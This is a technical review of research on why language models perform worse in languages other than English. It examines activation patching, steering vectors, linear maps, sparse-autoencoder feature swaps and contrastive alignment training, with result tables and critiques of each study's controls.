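The experiment shows that patching in the right English hidden state is often enough to correct an answer. Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is primarily responsible for wrong answers in other languages. That doesn't follow, because the patch replaces the Italian hidden state with the result of fourteen layers of processing the same passage, question and options in English. By then, the hidden state may already favour the content of the right option, such as "in a duel format". The control rules out the letter as the full explanation, but not the content, because the unrelated question had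 a different answer. The patch could therefore correct answers even if misalignment wasn't the main cause of the errors.

The sample also contains only questions on which the model does better in English. Llama 3.1 8B answered 624 Belebele questions correctly in Italian, but it got 49 of those wrong in English. Replacing the Italian hidden states with English ones for every question would probably have made it get many of those 49 wrong.

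Qian and Scherrer (2026) used stricter controls in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They studied 943 cases across nine language pairs in which Gemma 3 4B answered a Belebele question correctly in one language of the pair and wrongly in the other. They replaced the failing run's hidden state at the last token with one of three others: the successful run's state for the same question, a successful state for a different question, or the average of all successful states.

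Patching in the same question's state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Accuracy never rose above about 26% with a different question's state and stayed at about 24% with the average state, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Results were similar in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correction therefore seems to come from information about the particular question, not from a general property of successful hidden states.

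This is still not a fair test of a general shift towards English, because replacing a hidden state with an average also removes the information the model had computed about the question. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state (steering) keeps that information.

Qian and Scherrer tried adding a vector during translation. They computed it as the average difference between successful and failing hidden states across six pairs of prompts, where the successful prompt translated into English and the failing one into another language. Adding this vector at layer 16 of Gemma made the model write in English about as reliably as copying the matching hidden state did. One layer later, copying the matching state began to work better than copying a state from a different sentence. The same vector can therefore change the output language for every sentence, but the content has to come from the sentence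 itself.

In another seven pairs, both prompts translated into the same language, so only the content could improve. Patching layer 17 with the matching state raised the translation score by 1.8 points on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. Patching in a state from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4 points. In one of these pairs, the successful prompt translated a sentence from Hindi and the failing one translated it from Kashmiri. The useful hidden state therefore doesn't have to come from English input, which makes it less likely that closeness to English itself is what matters.

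### Understanding the question

If English hidden states help because they represent the question's meaning better, an English translation should help too. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, using Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in ten languages. These models reason mostly in English, whatever the language of the question, so they can fail when interpreting the question, reasoning, or writing the final reply.

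Kang and colleagues measured how the model's interpretation of a question affects its score by starting its reasoning with a correct English translation of the question. To measure errors in the final reply, they scored the answer in the reasoning instead. On the easiest of three sets of maths problems, Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. With the translation, the Swahili score rose to 88.0%.

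The two changes can interact, so Kang and colleagues averaged the effect of each one with and without the other. If $S_0$ is the original accuracy, $S_U$ the accuracy with the translation, $S_T$ the accuracy with the answer taken from the reasoning, and $S_{UT}$ the accuracy with both, the contribution of understanding is

$$\phi_U=\tfrac12\left[(S_U-S_0)+(S_{UT}-S_T)\right]$$

For Swahili, understanding accounts for half of (88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7), or 58.6 points, which is 87% of the 67.2-point gap with English. By the same calculation, the final reply accounts for 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%. Understanding also accounted for most of the gap on harder maths problems and on a science test, although its share was smaller for widely used languages.

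"Understanding" here includes every benefit of a translation, which may include the benefit of having a second version of the question. The share for reasoning is whatever the two interventions leave unexplained. But another result supports the same conclusion. Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations into English had a correlation of 0.95 with its maths accuracy relative to its best language.

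Kang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect failures of understanding from the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning. They counted a question as a failure of understanding if the model got it wrong without the translation but right with it. When the classifier predicted a failure, they added a translation by GPT-4.1 and let the model reason again, a method they call selective translation.

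| Test | | No translation | Selective translation | Every question translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maths | Accuracy | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| | Questions translated | 0% | 19.3% | 100% |
| Science | Accuracy | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| | Questions translated | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |

On the maths problems, translating about a fifth of the questions was nearly as good as translating all of them. The classifier sent 86% of the Swahili questions for translation, so most of the reduction in translation came from languages that needed little help. On the science test, selective translation achieved less than half the gain from full translation.

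Failures of understanding also persist after a lot of additional training. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili, using about ten billion tokens per language. They gave each version the same tests in its own language and in English. Each version reasoned in its own language both times, so only the language of the questions changed.

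All five versions scored higher on the English questions, though this training included no English. The difference was 1.3 to 1.4 points for the three European languages, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues attribute it to the original model's training, which probably included far more English than Swahili. Errors in the translated tests could also explain some of the difference.

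### Swapping the middle layers

Lasbordes and colleagues also measured how much worse models score when they reason in a language other than English. For each language, they trained a second version of the model on the same questions and answers, but with the reasoning in English. Averaged over five tests, the versions that reasoned in English scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher.

Lasbordes and colleagues then compared how training had changed the parameters of the models for different languages. In layers 13 to 22, the changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, while in the first and last layers they were much less alike. They took this as a sign that the middle layers contain a largely shared reasoning core. Without any further training, they replaced these layers in each non-English model with the corresponding layers of a model trained entirely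 on English. This method, called layer swap, comes from earlier work on short maths problems.

| Average accuracy over five tests | French | German | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in its own language | 72.4% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 67.0% |
| Same, with English middle layers | 74.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning in English | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 73.9% | 70.5% |

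The swap closed 89% of the gap in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. In Spanish, the model with the English layers did slightly better than the one that reasoned in English. The gaps were small, so a half-point difference in a test score changes these percentages considerably. The models still reasoned in their own languages.

Layer swap inserts layers from the English model, whereas patching inserts a finished English hidden state. The hidden states that reach layer 13 still come from the French model's early layers, and the English layers could use them without adjustment, so they must already have been in a broadly compatible form. The French model's weakness seems to lie partly in what its middle layers do with those hidden states. Middle layers from the Chinese or German model didn't improve results in French, so the benefit seems to depend on the reasoning skill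 that training in English added. Lasbordes and colleagues didn't measure whether the swap made the hidden states more similar to English ones, so their experiment doesn't show that closer alignment caused the improvement.

### Putting the answer into words

A model may understand a question, find the answer and still fail to express it in the right language. Multiple-choice tests hide this failure because the answer is a letter, and maths problems mostly hide it because the answer is a number. That may be one reason Kang and colleagues found so few errors in the final reply.

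*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model first solves the task and then translates the result internally into the output language, and that failures in this translation step account for a large share of poor output in low-resource languages. The evidence comes from two models translating single words from three source languages into 36 target languages. In many of the failures, the middle layers already contained the right concept, expressed in one or more high-resource languages, but the model didn't produce the word in the low-resource language.

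The order of steps that Qian and Scherrer found in translation is compatible with this. In Gemma, a tendency to answer in English appeared at layer 16, the content at layer 17, and a specific non-English output language mostly at layers 22 to 24. The other two models showed the same order. Patching the last token at these later layers switched at most 12% of outputs between Nynorsk (a written standard of Norwegian) and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The information that separates such closely related languages may lie at other tokens or in several layers at once.

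*When Meanings Meet* also reports that patching in a concept averaged over several languages improved translation into English more than into Chinese, and into Chinese more than into Russian, which made up a smaller share of the model's training data. The average used largely the same languages in each case, so the difference probably comes from how well the model can express the concept in each target language.

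When the middle layers already contain the answer in an English-like form and the model goes wrong in the step after that, making the hidden state closer to English would do little to fix the failure.

### Similar features that can't replace each other

Two languages can also look alike on a similarity measure without being interchangeable in practice. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested this on grade-school maths problems in six languages, with five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximated each hidden state as a sum of at most 128 directions, called features, chosen from several thousand.

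For the same problem in two languages, they found the set $S$ of features that were active in both. They then gave the shared features in one language the strengths that they had in the other and left everything else alone:

$$h'=h+\sum_{j\in S}\left(f_j^{\text{other}}-f_j\right)d_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. If the shared features have the same function in both languages, the swap should hardly affect the model's next-token probabilities. Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. They subtracted the change caused by swaps within one language and divided the result by the number of swapped features.

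One experiment compared an ordinary autoencoder with one also trained to give similar features to the same problem in every language. The extra training made features more similar across languages, as measured by CKA, at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers tested.

| Model | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 25 of 25 |
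| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest increases in similarity, up to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but little improvement in the middle of its tested range. In Gemma, two languages already shared 87% to 96% of their active features before the extra training, and the training made swaps more disruptive at every layer.

Even the improvement in Qwen is less clear than it appears from the count, because disruption is averaged per feature. At layer 17 of the 1.7B model, the extra training raised the number of shared features from about 19 to 47. Disruption per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, but total disruption rose from about 0.88 to 1.36. The swap also changed the model's most likely next token in 30.0% of cases, up from 25.8%.

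The extra training changed only the autoencoder, not the models' hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that a similarity score can rise without the languages becoming more interchangeable, but it doesn't show what would happen if the hidden states themselves became more similar. A lack of interchangeability also doesn't have to cause wrong answers, since Bogdanov and Huang used only problems that each model had solved correctly in all six languages.

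## Does shifting hidden states towards English narrow the gap?

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states of every question in a language, so it can move them towards English without a translation. Activation patching needs the English version of each question, and anyone who has that can give it to the model instead. In most published tests, steering raises accuracy, typically by one to five points, which is often less than half of the gap to English. Some experiments gained nearly as much by moving hidden states away from English, so it is doubtful that closeness to English is what helps.

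### Adding a language vector

Lim and colleagues computed a separate vector for each language and each test, using 50 randomly chosen questions that existed in both English and the other language. For Swahili, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h_\ell(q_i^{\text{en}})-h_\ell(q_i^{\text{sw}})\right)$$

where $h_\ell(q)$ is the hidden state at the last token of question $q$, just before the model names an answer letter. When the model reads a new Swahili question, they add the vector at that token and let the remaining layers run as usual:

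$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\gamma v_\ell$$

The strength $\gamma$ sets how far the hidden state moves. When $\gamma = 1$, the average Swahili state moves to the average English state. A negative $\gamma$ moves the hidden state away from English.

In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose with steering strength and peaked at strengths between 2 and 3. The steered model's answers agreed more with its English answers, and it correctly answered more of the questions it had got right in English. Negative strengths made its answers diverge from the English ones and noticeably lowered accuracy. Steering worked best in the middle layers.

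A peak above 1 is odd if the aim is to match English, since a strength of 2 overshoots the English average by the original distance. One possible reason is that the vector changes only one token. Later layers keep adding information from the other tokens' unchanged Swahili hidden states, so a lasting effect may need a larger shift. The vector could also contain something useful besides the language, such as a tendency to commit to an answer.

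Steering produced smaller gains on MMLU, which covers many subjects, than on Belebele, and Lim and colleagues suggest that each topic would need its own vector. They plot the gains without English scores, so readers can't work out how much of the gap steering closed.

### A linear map instead of a vector

A vector can correct only the constant part of the difference between two languages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, fitted a matrix at each layer that turns a sentence's hidden state into that of its English translation as accurately as possible:

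$$W_\ell=\arg\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\left\|W h_{\ell}(x_i)-h_{\ell}(x_i^{\text{en}})\right\|^2$$

They then added the mapped state to the original at the last token of the question, $h'=h+\alpha W h$, and chose $\alpha$ for each language and task on separate validation questions. With 500 sentence pairs and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, many different matrices fit the pairs perfectly, so a good fit doesn't mean the matrix has captured a general relation between the languages.

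They tested the method mainly on BLOOMZ 7B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. Average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 5.0 points on all five multiple-choice tests. The map beat a difference-of-means vector by 0.5 to 2.0 points, but they added the vector at many tokens and applied the map at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a matrix instead of a vector.

The tables give no scores for questions written in English, but they include scores for the same questions translated into English by Google Translate. These are a reasonable stand-in, though probably slightly low because translation introduces errors. For the languages in BLOOMZ's training data, translation helped on only one test, the cause-and-effect test XCOPA. There, the map raised the score from 69.0% to 72.6%, closing 79% of the gap to the 73.5% reached with translation. The gaps were much wider for languages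 missing from the training data, which include German and Japanese as well as Estonian and Thai.

| Test, languages missing from training | Original question | With the map | Translated question | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 52.4% | 56.1% | 73.1% | 18% |
| Story completion | 57.8% | 67.2% | 80.1% | 42% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 53.1% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 47% |
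| Common-sense questions | 34.6% | 35.6% | 64.4% | 3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (XNLI) | 41.5% | 43.5% | 52.0% | 19% |

In several of these languages, the model's hidden states probably contain too little of the question's meaning for a map to help. A matrix can rearrange information already in the hidden state, but it can't supply the meaning of a word the model never learned.

### Moving English examples towards the question

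Steering can also move hidden states away from English. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. Their steering vector is the average hidden state in the other language minus the average in English, taken over all tokens of parallel question-and-answer sequences. They usually added it to the hidden states of the English examples, to move them towards the language of the question.

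They tested three models on two sets of maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and on XNLI, in 19 languages altogether. The natural comparison is with the score when the examples are in the same language as the question, although the reasoning steps in those examples stayed in English.

| Model | Test | English examples | With the vector | Examples in the question's language | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
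| Llama 3.1 8B | MGSM | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 68% |
| | XNLI | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 80% |
| | MSVAMP | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MGSM | 69.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 68% |
| | XNLI | 74.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% | No gap |
| | MSVAMP | 75.2% | 76.7% | 77.7% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MGSM | 81.6% | 84.2% | 84.7% | 85% |
| | XNLI | 72.7% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 52% |
| | MSVAMP | 82.1% | 83.9% | 83.0% | All of it |

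These are shares of the loss from having examples in the wrong language, which is only a small part of the gap to English. Another study, using different prompts, measured 77.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on MGSM in English. If that figure is about right here, the vector closed roughly 30% of the gap.

Some of the gain also has nothing to do with language. For each language, Kirtane and Huang chose the best of 96 combinations of layer, strength and position on validation questions, and kept the unsteered model if none of them helped. A random vector can benefit from the same search. On MGSM, random vectors of matching length raised Llama's accuracy by 1.4 points to 62.4%, compared with a gain of 4.9 points from steering towards English. On XNLI, random vectors accounted for 2.0 of the 2.9 points gained. The MGSM result is more solid, with an average gain of 5.3 points (95% interval 3.0 to 7.8) over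 three repetitions with different examples.

The direction of the vector also matters. On MGSM, replacing the correct language's vector with that of the most similar language gave 63.6% accuracy, and using that of the most distant language gave 62.1%, no better than a random vector. Translating the examples into the question's language with the same model reached 66.1%, about the same as steering with the correct vector, but used an average of 324 extra tokens per question.

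The effect of the vectors also depended on the text used to compute them. Vectors computed from general sentences in FLORES-200 raised Llama's MGSM score by only 1.0 point and lowered its XNLI score by 2.5 points. This fits the earlier evidence that a language's offset changes with the kind of text.

### Towards English and back again

Shifting hidden states towards English can make a model answer in English when it has to write a full solution rather than just name a letter in a multiple-choice test. *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two vectors, one after the other.

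They computed the first vector from 100 maths problems, as the average difference between the last hidden state of the model's English solution and that of its solution in the other language. They took the second from two short instructions, "Please answer this question in English" and the equivalent request for the other language, written in that language. This vector points from English back to the other language. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the first vector worked best near layer 20 and the second near layer 23. They added both for every token the model wrote, and after each addition rescaled the hidden state to its original length:

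$$\tilde h=(h+\alpha v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h+\alpha v\|}$$

The best strengths were 1 for the first vector and 0.75 for the second. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on MGSM in seven languages.

| | Accuracy | Replies in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.9% | 84.7% |
| First vector only | 71.3% | 26.2% |
| Both vectors | 70.0% | 92.7% |

With only the first vector, the model mostly wrote in English, so much of the 4.4-point gain may come from the known benefit of reasoning in English. But when the second vector was added, the model again wrote in the language of the question and kept 3.1 of those points. This suggests that a few layers of computation in a more English-like form can help even when the model writes in Thai or Russian.

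The two vectors still closed only a small share of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, which Han and colleagues found solved 93.2% of grade-school maths problems in English. They closed about 13% of the average gap once German is included, and about 6% in Swahili, where accuracy rose from 12.4% to 17.2%. Llama 3.1 8B did better in German, where accuracy rose from 67.2% to 71.2%, closing 40% of the gap to its 77.2% in English.

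Li and colleagues report an average gain of 5.5 points across four tests and six models, three of which also process images. For the language models, they computed the vectors from 100 problems in MGSM, one of the tests, but the vectors also helped on MSVAMP, which they had not used to compute them.

### Is English the right direction?

Li and colleagues also reversed the first vector, pushing hidden states away from English while the model processed the question. On MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over eight languages rose by 3.0 points, nearly as much as the 3.2 points from the two-vector method. Their explanation is that a bias towards English distorts the meaning of other languages in the early layers. But the same reversal lowered the accuracy of the model's image-processing version by 3.9 points on a test of maths problems with pictures. They report no control with random vectors,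 so it is hard to say how much of either change depends on the vector's direction.

Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *SteerEval*, where models scored the quality of summaries in German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They added language vectors to the models and measured how closely the scores matched human ratings. They searched strengths from −5 to 5, where positive strengths point towards English and negative ones point away from it. For the language models, the best strength on validation data was negative in 29 of 40 settings.

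This makes some sense, because one of the two scoring methods uses the probability the model gives to the summary's own words. Those words are in German or Turkish, and the best layer was usually the last one, where the model is choosing words. The improvements were also small. With one vector averaged over all five languages, the correlation between the probability-based scores and human ratings rose by at most 0.012, for example from 0.282 to 0.294 for Llama 3.1 8B in Russian. COMET, a smaller encoder-based metric, gained up to 0.037 from the averaged vector. The published correlations leave out English, so the share of the gap that shifting closes is unknown.

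*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) tested steering hidden states towards the target language instead of towards English. Wang and Koehn ran 500 groups of parallel sentences through Gemma 3 12B and used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into features. For each language, they picked the three features whose average strength differed most from the average over the other languages. They turned these features back into a vector and added it at the last token of the last layer, with a strength chosen on validation questions in that language.

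Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% on XCOPA, from 45.6% to 49.8% on XNLI, and from 54.8% to 62.6% on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paper also compares this method with six others, all of which add something to the last hidden state.

| What they added | XCOPA | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.5% | 45.6% | 54.8% |
| Language features, relative to the other languages | 65.8% | 49.8% | 62.6% |
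| Language features, relative to English | Above 65.8% | 48.6% | 63.4% |
| Whole hidden state with features edited, relative to the other languages | Above 65.8% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Whole hidden state with features edited, relative to English | Above 65.8% | 46.8% | 67.7% |
| Linear map to English, as in Wang and colleagues | Above 65.8% | 45.8% | 67.5% |
| The three positions in the hidden state that differ most | Small gain | 45.8% | 55.2% |
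| The hidden state itself (scaling) | Near 54.5% | 45.6% | 54.8% |

The map to English beat the language features on two of the three tests and did almost nothing on XNLI, so neither direction wins overall. But most of these results probably say little about language, because of where the vector goes. After the last layer, the model only rescales the hidden state and scores the possible words. On a question with options A and B, the choice depends on the sign of

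$$(u_A-u_B)\cdot(h+\alpha v)=(u_A-u_B)\cdot h+\alpha\,(u_A-u_B)\cdot v$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output vectors of the two letters, with the model's fixed rescaling of each position included. The last term is the same for every question in a language. Adding a language vector here can only make the model favour A or B more often across the board.

A shift that changes A's lead over B by the same amount on every question can still raise accuracy if the model is biased towards one answer. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 3 on a question whose answer is A, and by 1 on a question whose answer is B. The model answers A both times and gets one right. Subtracting 2 from both differences gives 1 and −1, so the model now gets both right, although it understands the questions no better.

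Bias towards one letter would also explain why Gemma 3 12B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on XCOPA, even in Italian and Chinese, while solving 80.5% of MGSM problems in four other languages. On MGSM, where the model writes out its solution, the same steering method gained only 0.6 points. The scaling control doesn't rule out letter bias, because the model rescales the last hidden state to a standard length, so multiplying it by a positive number can't change the answer.

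The argument doesn't apply to methods that add something different for each question, such as the linear map, or to steering in earlier layers. Wang and Koehn found that steering at layer 6 worked about as well as steering at the last layer on the XCOPA validation questions (gains of 13.9 and 13.4 points), and a vector added at layer 6 could do more than change which letter the model prefers. They don't report English scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap steering closed. A model that scores this close to chance probably has a problem with the prompt as well as with the language.

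Sparse autoencoders also add some uncertainty, because their training text can affect how well they steer a model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on English-only text with ones trained on multilingual text, and found that the multilingual ones controlled a model's output language more reliably, with the clearest improvement in Gemma 2 9B. The study measured language and text quality rather than accuracy on questions.

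### Language resources, script and model size

Low-resource languages can gain as many points as others and still close less of their gap. Li and colleagues report larger average gains in Thai and Swahili (7.5 points) than across all eight languages (5.5 points). In Kirtane and Huang's experiment, the vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's MGSM score in Swahili from 19.0% to 26.2%. This was one of its largest gains, but the model scored about 80% in most other languages. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for languages missing from the training data. Steering seems to work best for languages that the model already knows fairly well.

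The effect of script is less clear. Lim and colleagues found the largest Belebele gains in Latin-alphabet languages in which the model was weak. In Kirtane and Huang's tests of Llama, Latin-alphabet languages gained more on average than languages in other scripts on MGSM (6.3 points against 2.9) and XNLI (3.9 against 2.2), but less on MSVAMP (2.2 against 3.2). These averages cover four to eight languages per group, so one unusual language can change them considerably.

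Lim and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why steering towards English helped their smaller models more than their larger ones. The larger models may already perform close to their best, or their hidden states may be arranged less linearly, so that adding a vector corrects less.

Their own results are evidence against the explanation that larger models simply had less room to improve. The larger models were more accurate on average, but their accuracy also varied more between languages, so the weak languages still had plenty to gain. In Kirtane and Huang's results, gains also don't decline steadily with size. Qwen2.5 14B gained 2.7 points on MGSM, 1.9 on XNLI and 1.8 on MSVAMP, compared with 2.9, 0.7 and 1.5 for the 7B version. The larger model made these gains even though it had fewer errors left to correct on both maths tests. This comparison is limited because their vector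 points away from English and 7B to 14B is a narrow range.

In Qwen 2.5 32B, pushing the hidden states towards English could make answers on MMLU and the common-sense test more consistent with the English ones while lowering accuracy. Neither explanation predicts this. If a large model's hidden states were simply too non-linear for steering, the vector should have had little effect. The idea that large models store knowledge separately in each language fits better, because pushing such a model towards English may replace a good answer in the original language with a worse one.

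## Does training a model to align its languages narrow the gap?

Training on parallel sentences can move a sentence's hidden states towards those of its translation, whereas a steering vector moves every sentence in a language by the same amount. This training often brings translations much closer together, but it usually raises task scores by only a point or two over the same training without the alignment step, and in some experiments not at all. Languages in which the model starts out weak tend to gain the most.

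### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. For alignment, an obvious loss is the distance between a sentence's hidden state and that of its translation. But the model could bring this distance to zero by giving every sentence the same hidden state, so methods that use this loss also need a penalty that keeps the model close to its original form.

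The contrastive loss avoids the problem by comparing the translation with unrelated sentences. For a sentence $s$ with translation $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(s,t)=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_s,h_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left(\cos(h_s,h_v)/\tau\right)}$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, usually the mean over a sentence's tokens at one layer, and $v$ runs over the translation and the unrelated sentences in the same training batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the right translation from the batch if similarity alone decides. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count.

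Suppose the English insect sentence has a cosine of 0.90 with its Portuguese translation and cosines of 0.85 and 0.80 with two unrelated Portuguese sentences. With $\tau=0.1$, the right translation gets a probability of 51%, and the loss is 0.68. Raising its cosine to 0.95 increases the probability to 63%. If training also lowers the other two cosines to 0.60 and 0.50, the probability reaches 96% and the loss falls to 0.04. In decoders, even unrelated sentences start with very high cosines, so much of the loss's effect is to push unrelated sentences apart.

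If the unrelated sentences all come from the other language, the loss requires only weak alignment. Adding unrelated sentences from the same language makes it require strong alignment, because the translation must then also be closer to the original sentence than those are. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, tried both versions on pairs of translated words.

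### Doubts from the encoder years

Earlier studies had reported gains from alignment training, often from a single run on a single task. Wu and Dredze used four tasks and five random seeds. They aligned multilingual BERT and XLM-R on up to a million sentence pairs for each of eight languages, fine-tuned the models on English task data, and tested them in nine languages, including English.

| Model | Inference (XNLI) | Finding names | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
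|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| With weak alignment | 76.1 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| With strong alignment | 76.0 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large, no alignment | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

The differences between the first three rows are all smaller than the variation between seeds. Multilingual BERT did slightly better, gaining up to 0.7 points on tagging and parsing. A model with about twice the parameters did better than any aligned one on all four tasks, so Wu and Dredze suggested that larger models and more raw text would probably help more than alignment.

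Part of the problem may have been that the word pairs came from an automatic tool that makes mistakes. In *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues took the pairs from a bilingual dictionary instead. This raised XLM-R base's score on finding names from 60.4 to 63.9, while pairs from the automatic tool raised it to 61.4. On tagging, the dictionary pairs raised the score by 1.1 points and the automatic pairs lowered it by 0.2.

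The smallest model, distilmBERT, with 66 million parameters, gained the most from alignment. After training on English, it tagged Arabic words with 51.0% accuracy. Alignment raised this to 66.8%, above the 65.1% that XLM-R large reached without alignment. distilmBERT's accuracy on Spanish started at 84.1% and rose by at most 2.4 points. On natural language inference, none of the models improved significantly.

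Gaschi and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning on English changes alignment. Fine-tuning on tagging reduced it by up to 96%, while fine-tuning on inference increased it in every model. Alignment training therefore helped most on the task, and in the model, where fine-tuning reduced alignment most. This suggests that alignment training mainly makes up for alignment lost in fine-tuning and adds little where translations already match well, although three tasks are limited evidence.

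### Aligning the middle layers of a decoder

Liu and Niehues applied the method to decoders, encouraged by their finding that retrieval accuracy correlated with transfer. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by alternating between two kinds of step. One lowered the ordinary loss on slot filling in five languages. The other lowered the contrastive loss at the middle layer, using English sentences paired with translations into Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog. They needed little parallel text, only 264 sentence pairs for Javanese and 371 for Swahili.

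| | Llama 3, task training only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, task training only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy, all 20 languages | 39.4% | 73.2% | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| F1, five languages with task data | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| F1, fifteen languages without task data | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| F1, the five aligned languages among these | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
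| Gap between languages with and without task data | 16.4 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 21.7 |

The gap shrank by 1.1 points in both models, or 7% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Adding task data raised transfer much more. Llama scored more than five points higher in the fifteen languages when its slot-filling data covered five languages instead of only English.

Retrieval and transfer also came apart. Llama's retrieval accuracy nearly doubled, for a gain of 1.5 points in F1. Qwen gained slightly more in F1 although its retrieval accuracy didn't rise at all. In a second experiment, on translation, Qwen's retrieval accuracy rose from 38.8% to 75.6%, while its translations into three new languages hardly changed and its translations for the trained languages got slightly worse. (Those retrieval figures may be inflated, because some of the test sentences were also in the training data.)

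Liu and Niehues suggest that retrieval in Qwen was harder to improve on slot filling because many low-resource languages started at 0%. Retrieval accuracy also doesn't measure partial progress. A translation that moves from 500th place to second still counts as a miss, so Qwen's hidden states may have improved without raising its accuracy. The temperature could also matter. Liu and Niehues used 0.1 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, with batches of 32. If a translation has a cosine similarity of 1 and the other 31 sentences have a similarity of 0, the translation gets a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 0.1 but only 6% at 1.5, so Qwen's loss rewards good alignment much more weakly. But the same temperature did raise Qwen's retrieval accuracy on translation, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

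Retrieval accuracy can also rise a lot when the training covers only a few of the languages tested. When Liu and Niehues trained Llama only on German–English sentence pairs, with no task data, retrieval accuracy across all 20 languages rose from 39.1% to 71.9%. Perhaps the loss makes the model's averaged hidden states depend more on content in every language at once. If so, retrieval accuracy would be a poor guide to what the model has learned about Swahili in particular.

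### Which languages gained

Welsh, Javanese and Swahili account for about 75% of Llama's total gain over the fifteen languages and 85% of Qwen's. Llama's score in Javanese rose from 41.0 to 48.2, and Qwen's score in Welsh rose from 27.0 to 36.5. In the ten languages that had neither task data nor alignment data, Llama gained 0.5 points on average and Qwen gained 0.3. Llama got slightly worse in five of those ten.

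The alignment sentences were the only Welsh, Javanese and Swahili text in the training, so the models given only task training had none. Some of the gain could therefore come from any training on those languages, whether or not it pulls translations together. A run with the same sentences but mismatched translations would test this, but Liu and Niehues don't report one.

One of their own comparisons is harder to explain this way. When they aligned Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish instead, the average over the fifteen languages was almost as high (61.4), but those four gained only 1.1 points on average. The other eleven must have gained about 1.2 points on average without any alignment text of their own. Aligning Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, which already had task data, raised transfer by only 0.2 points.

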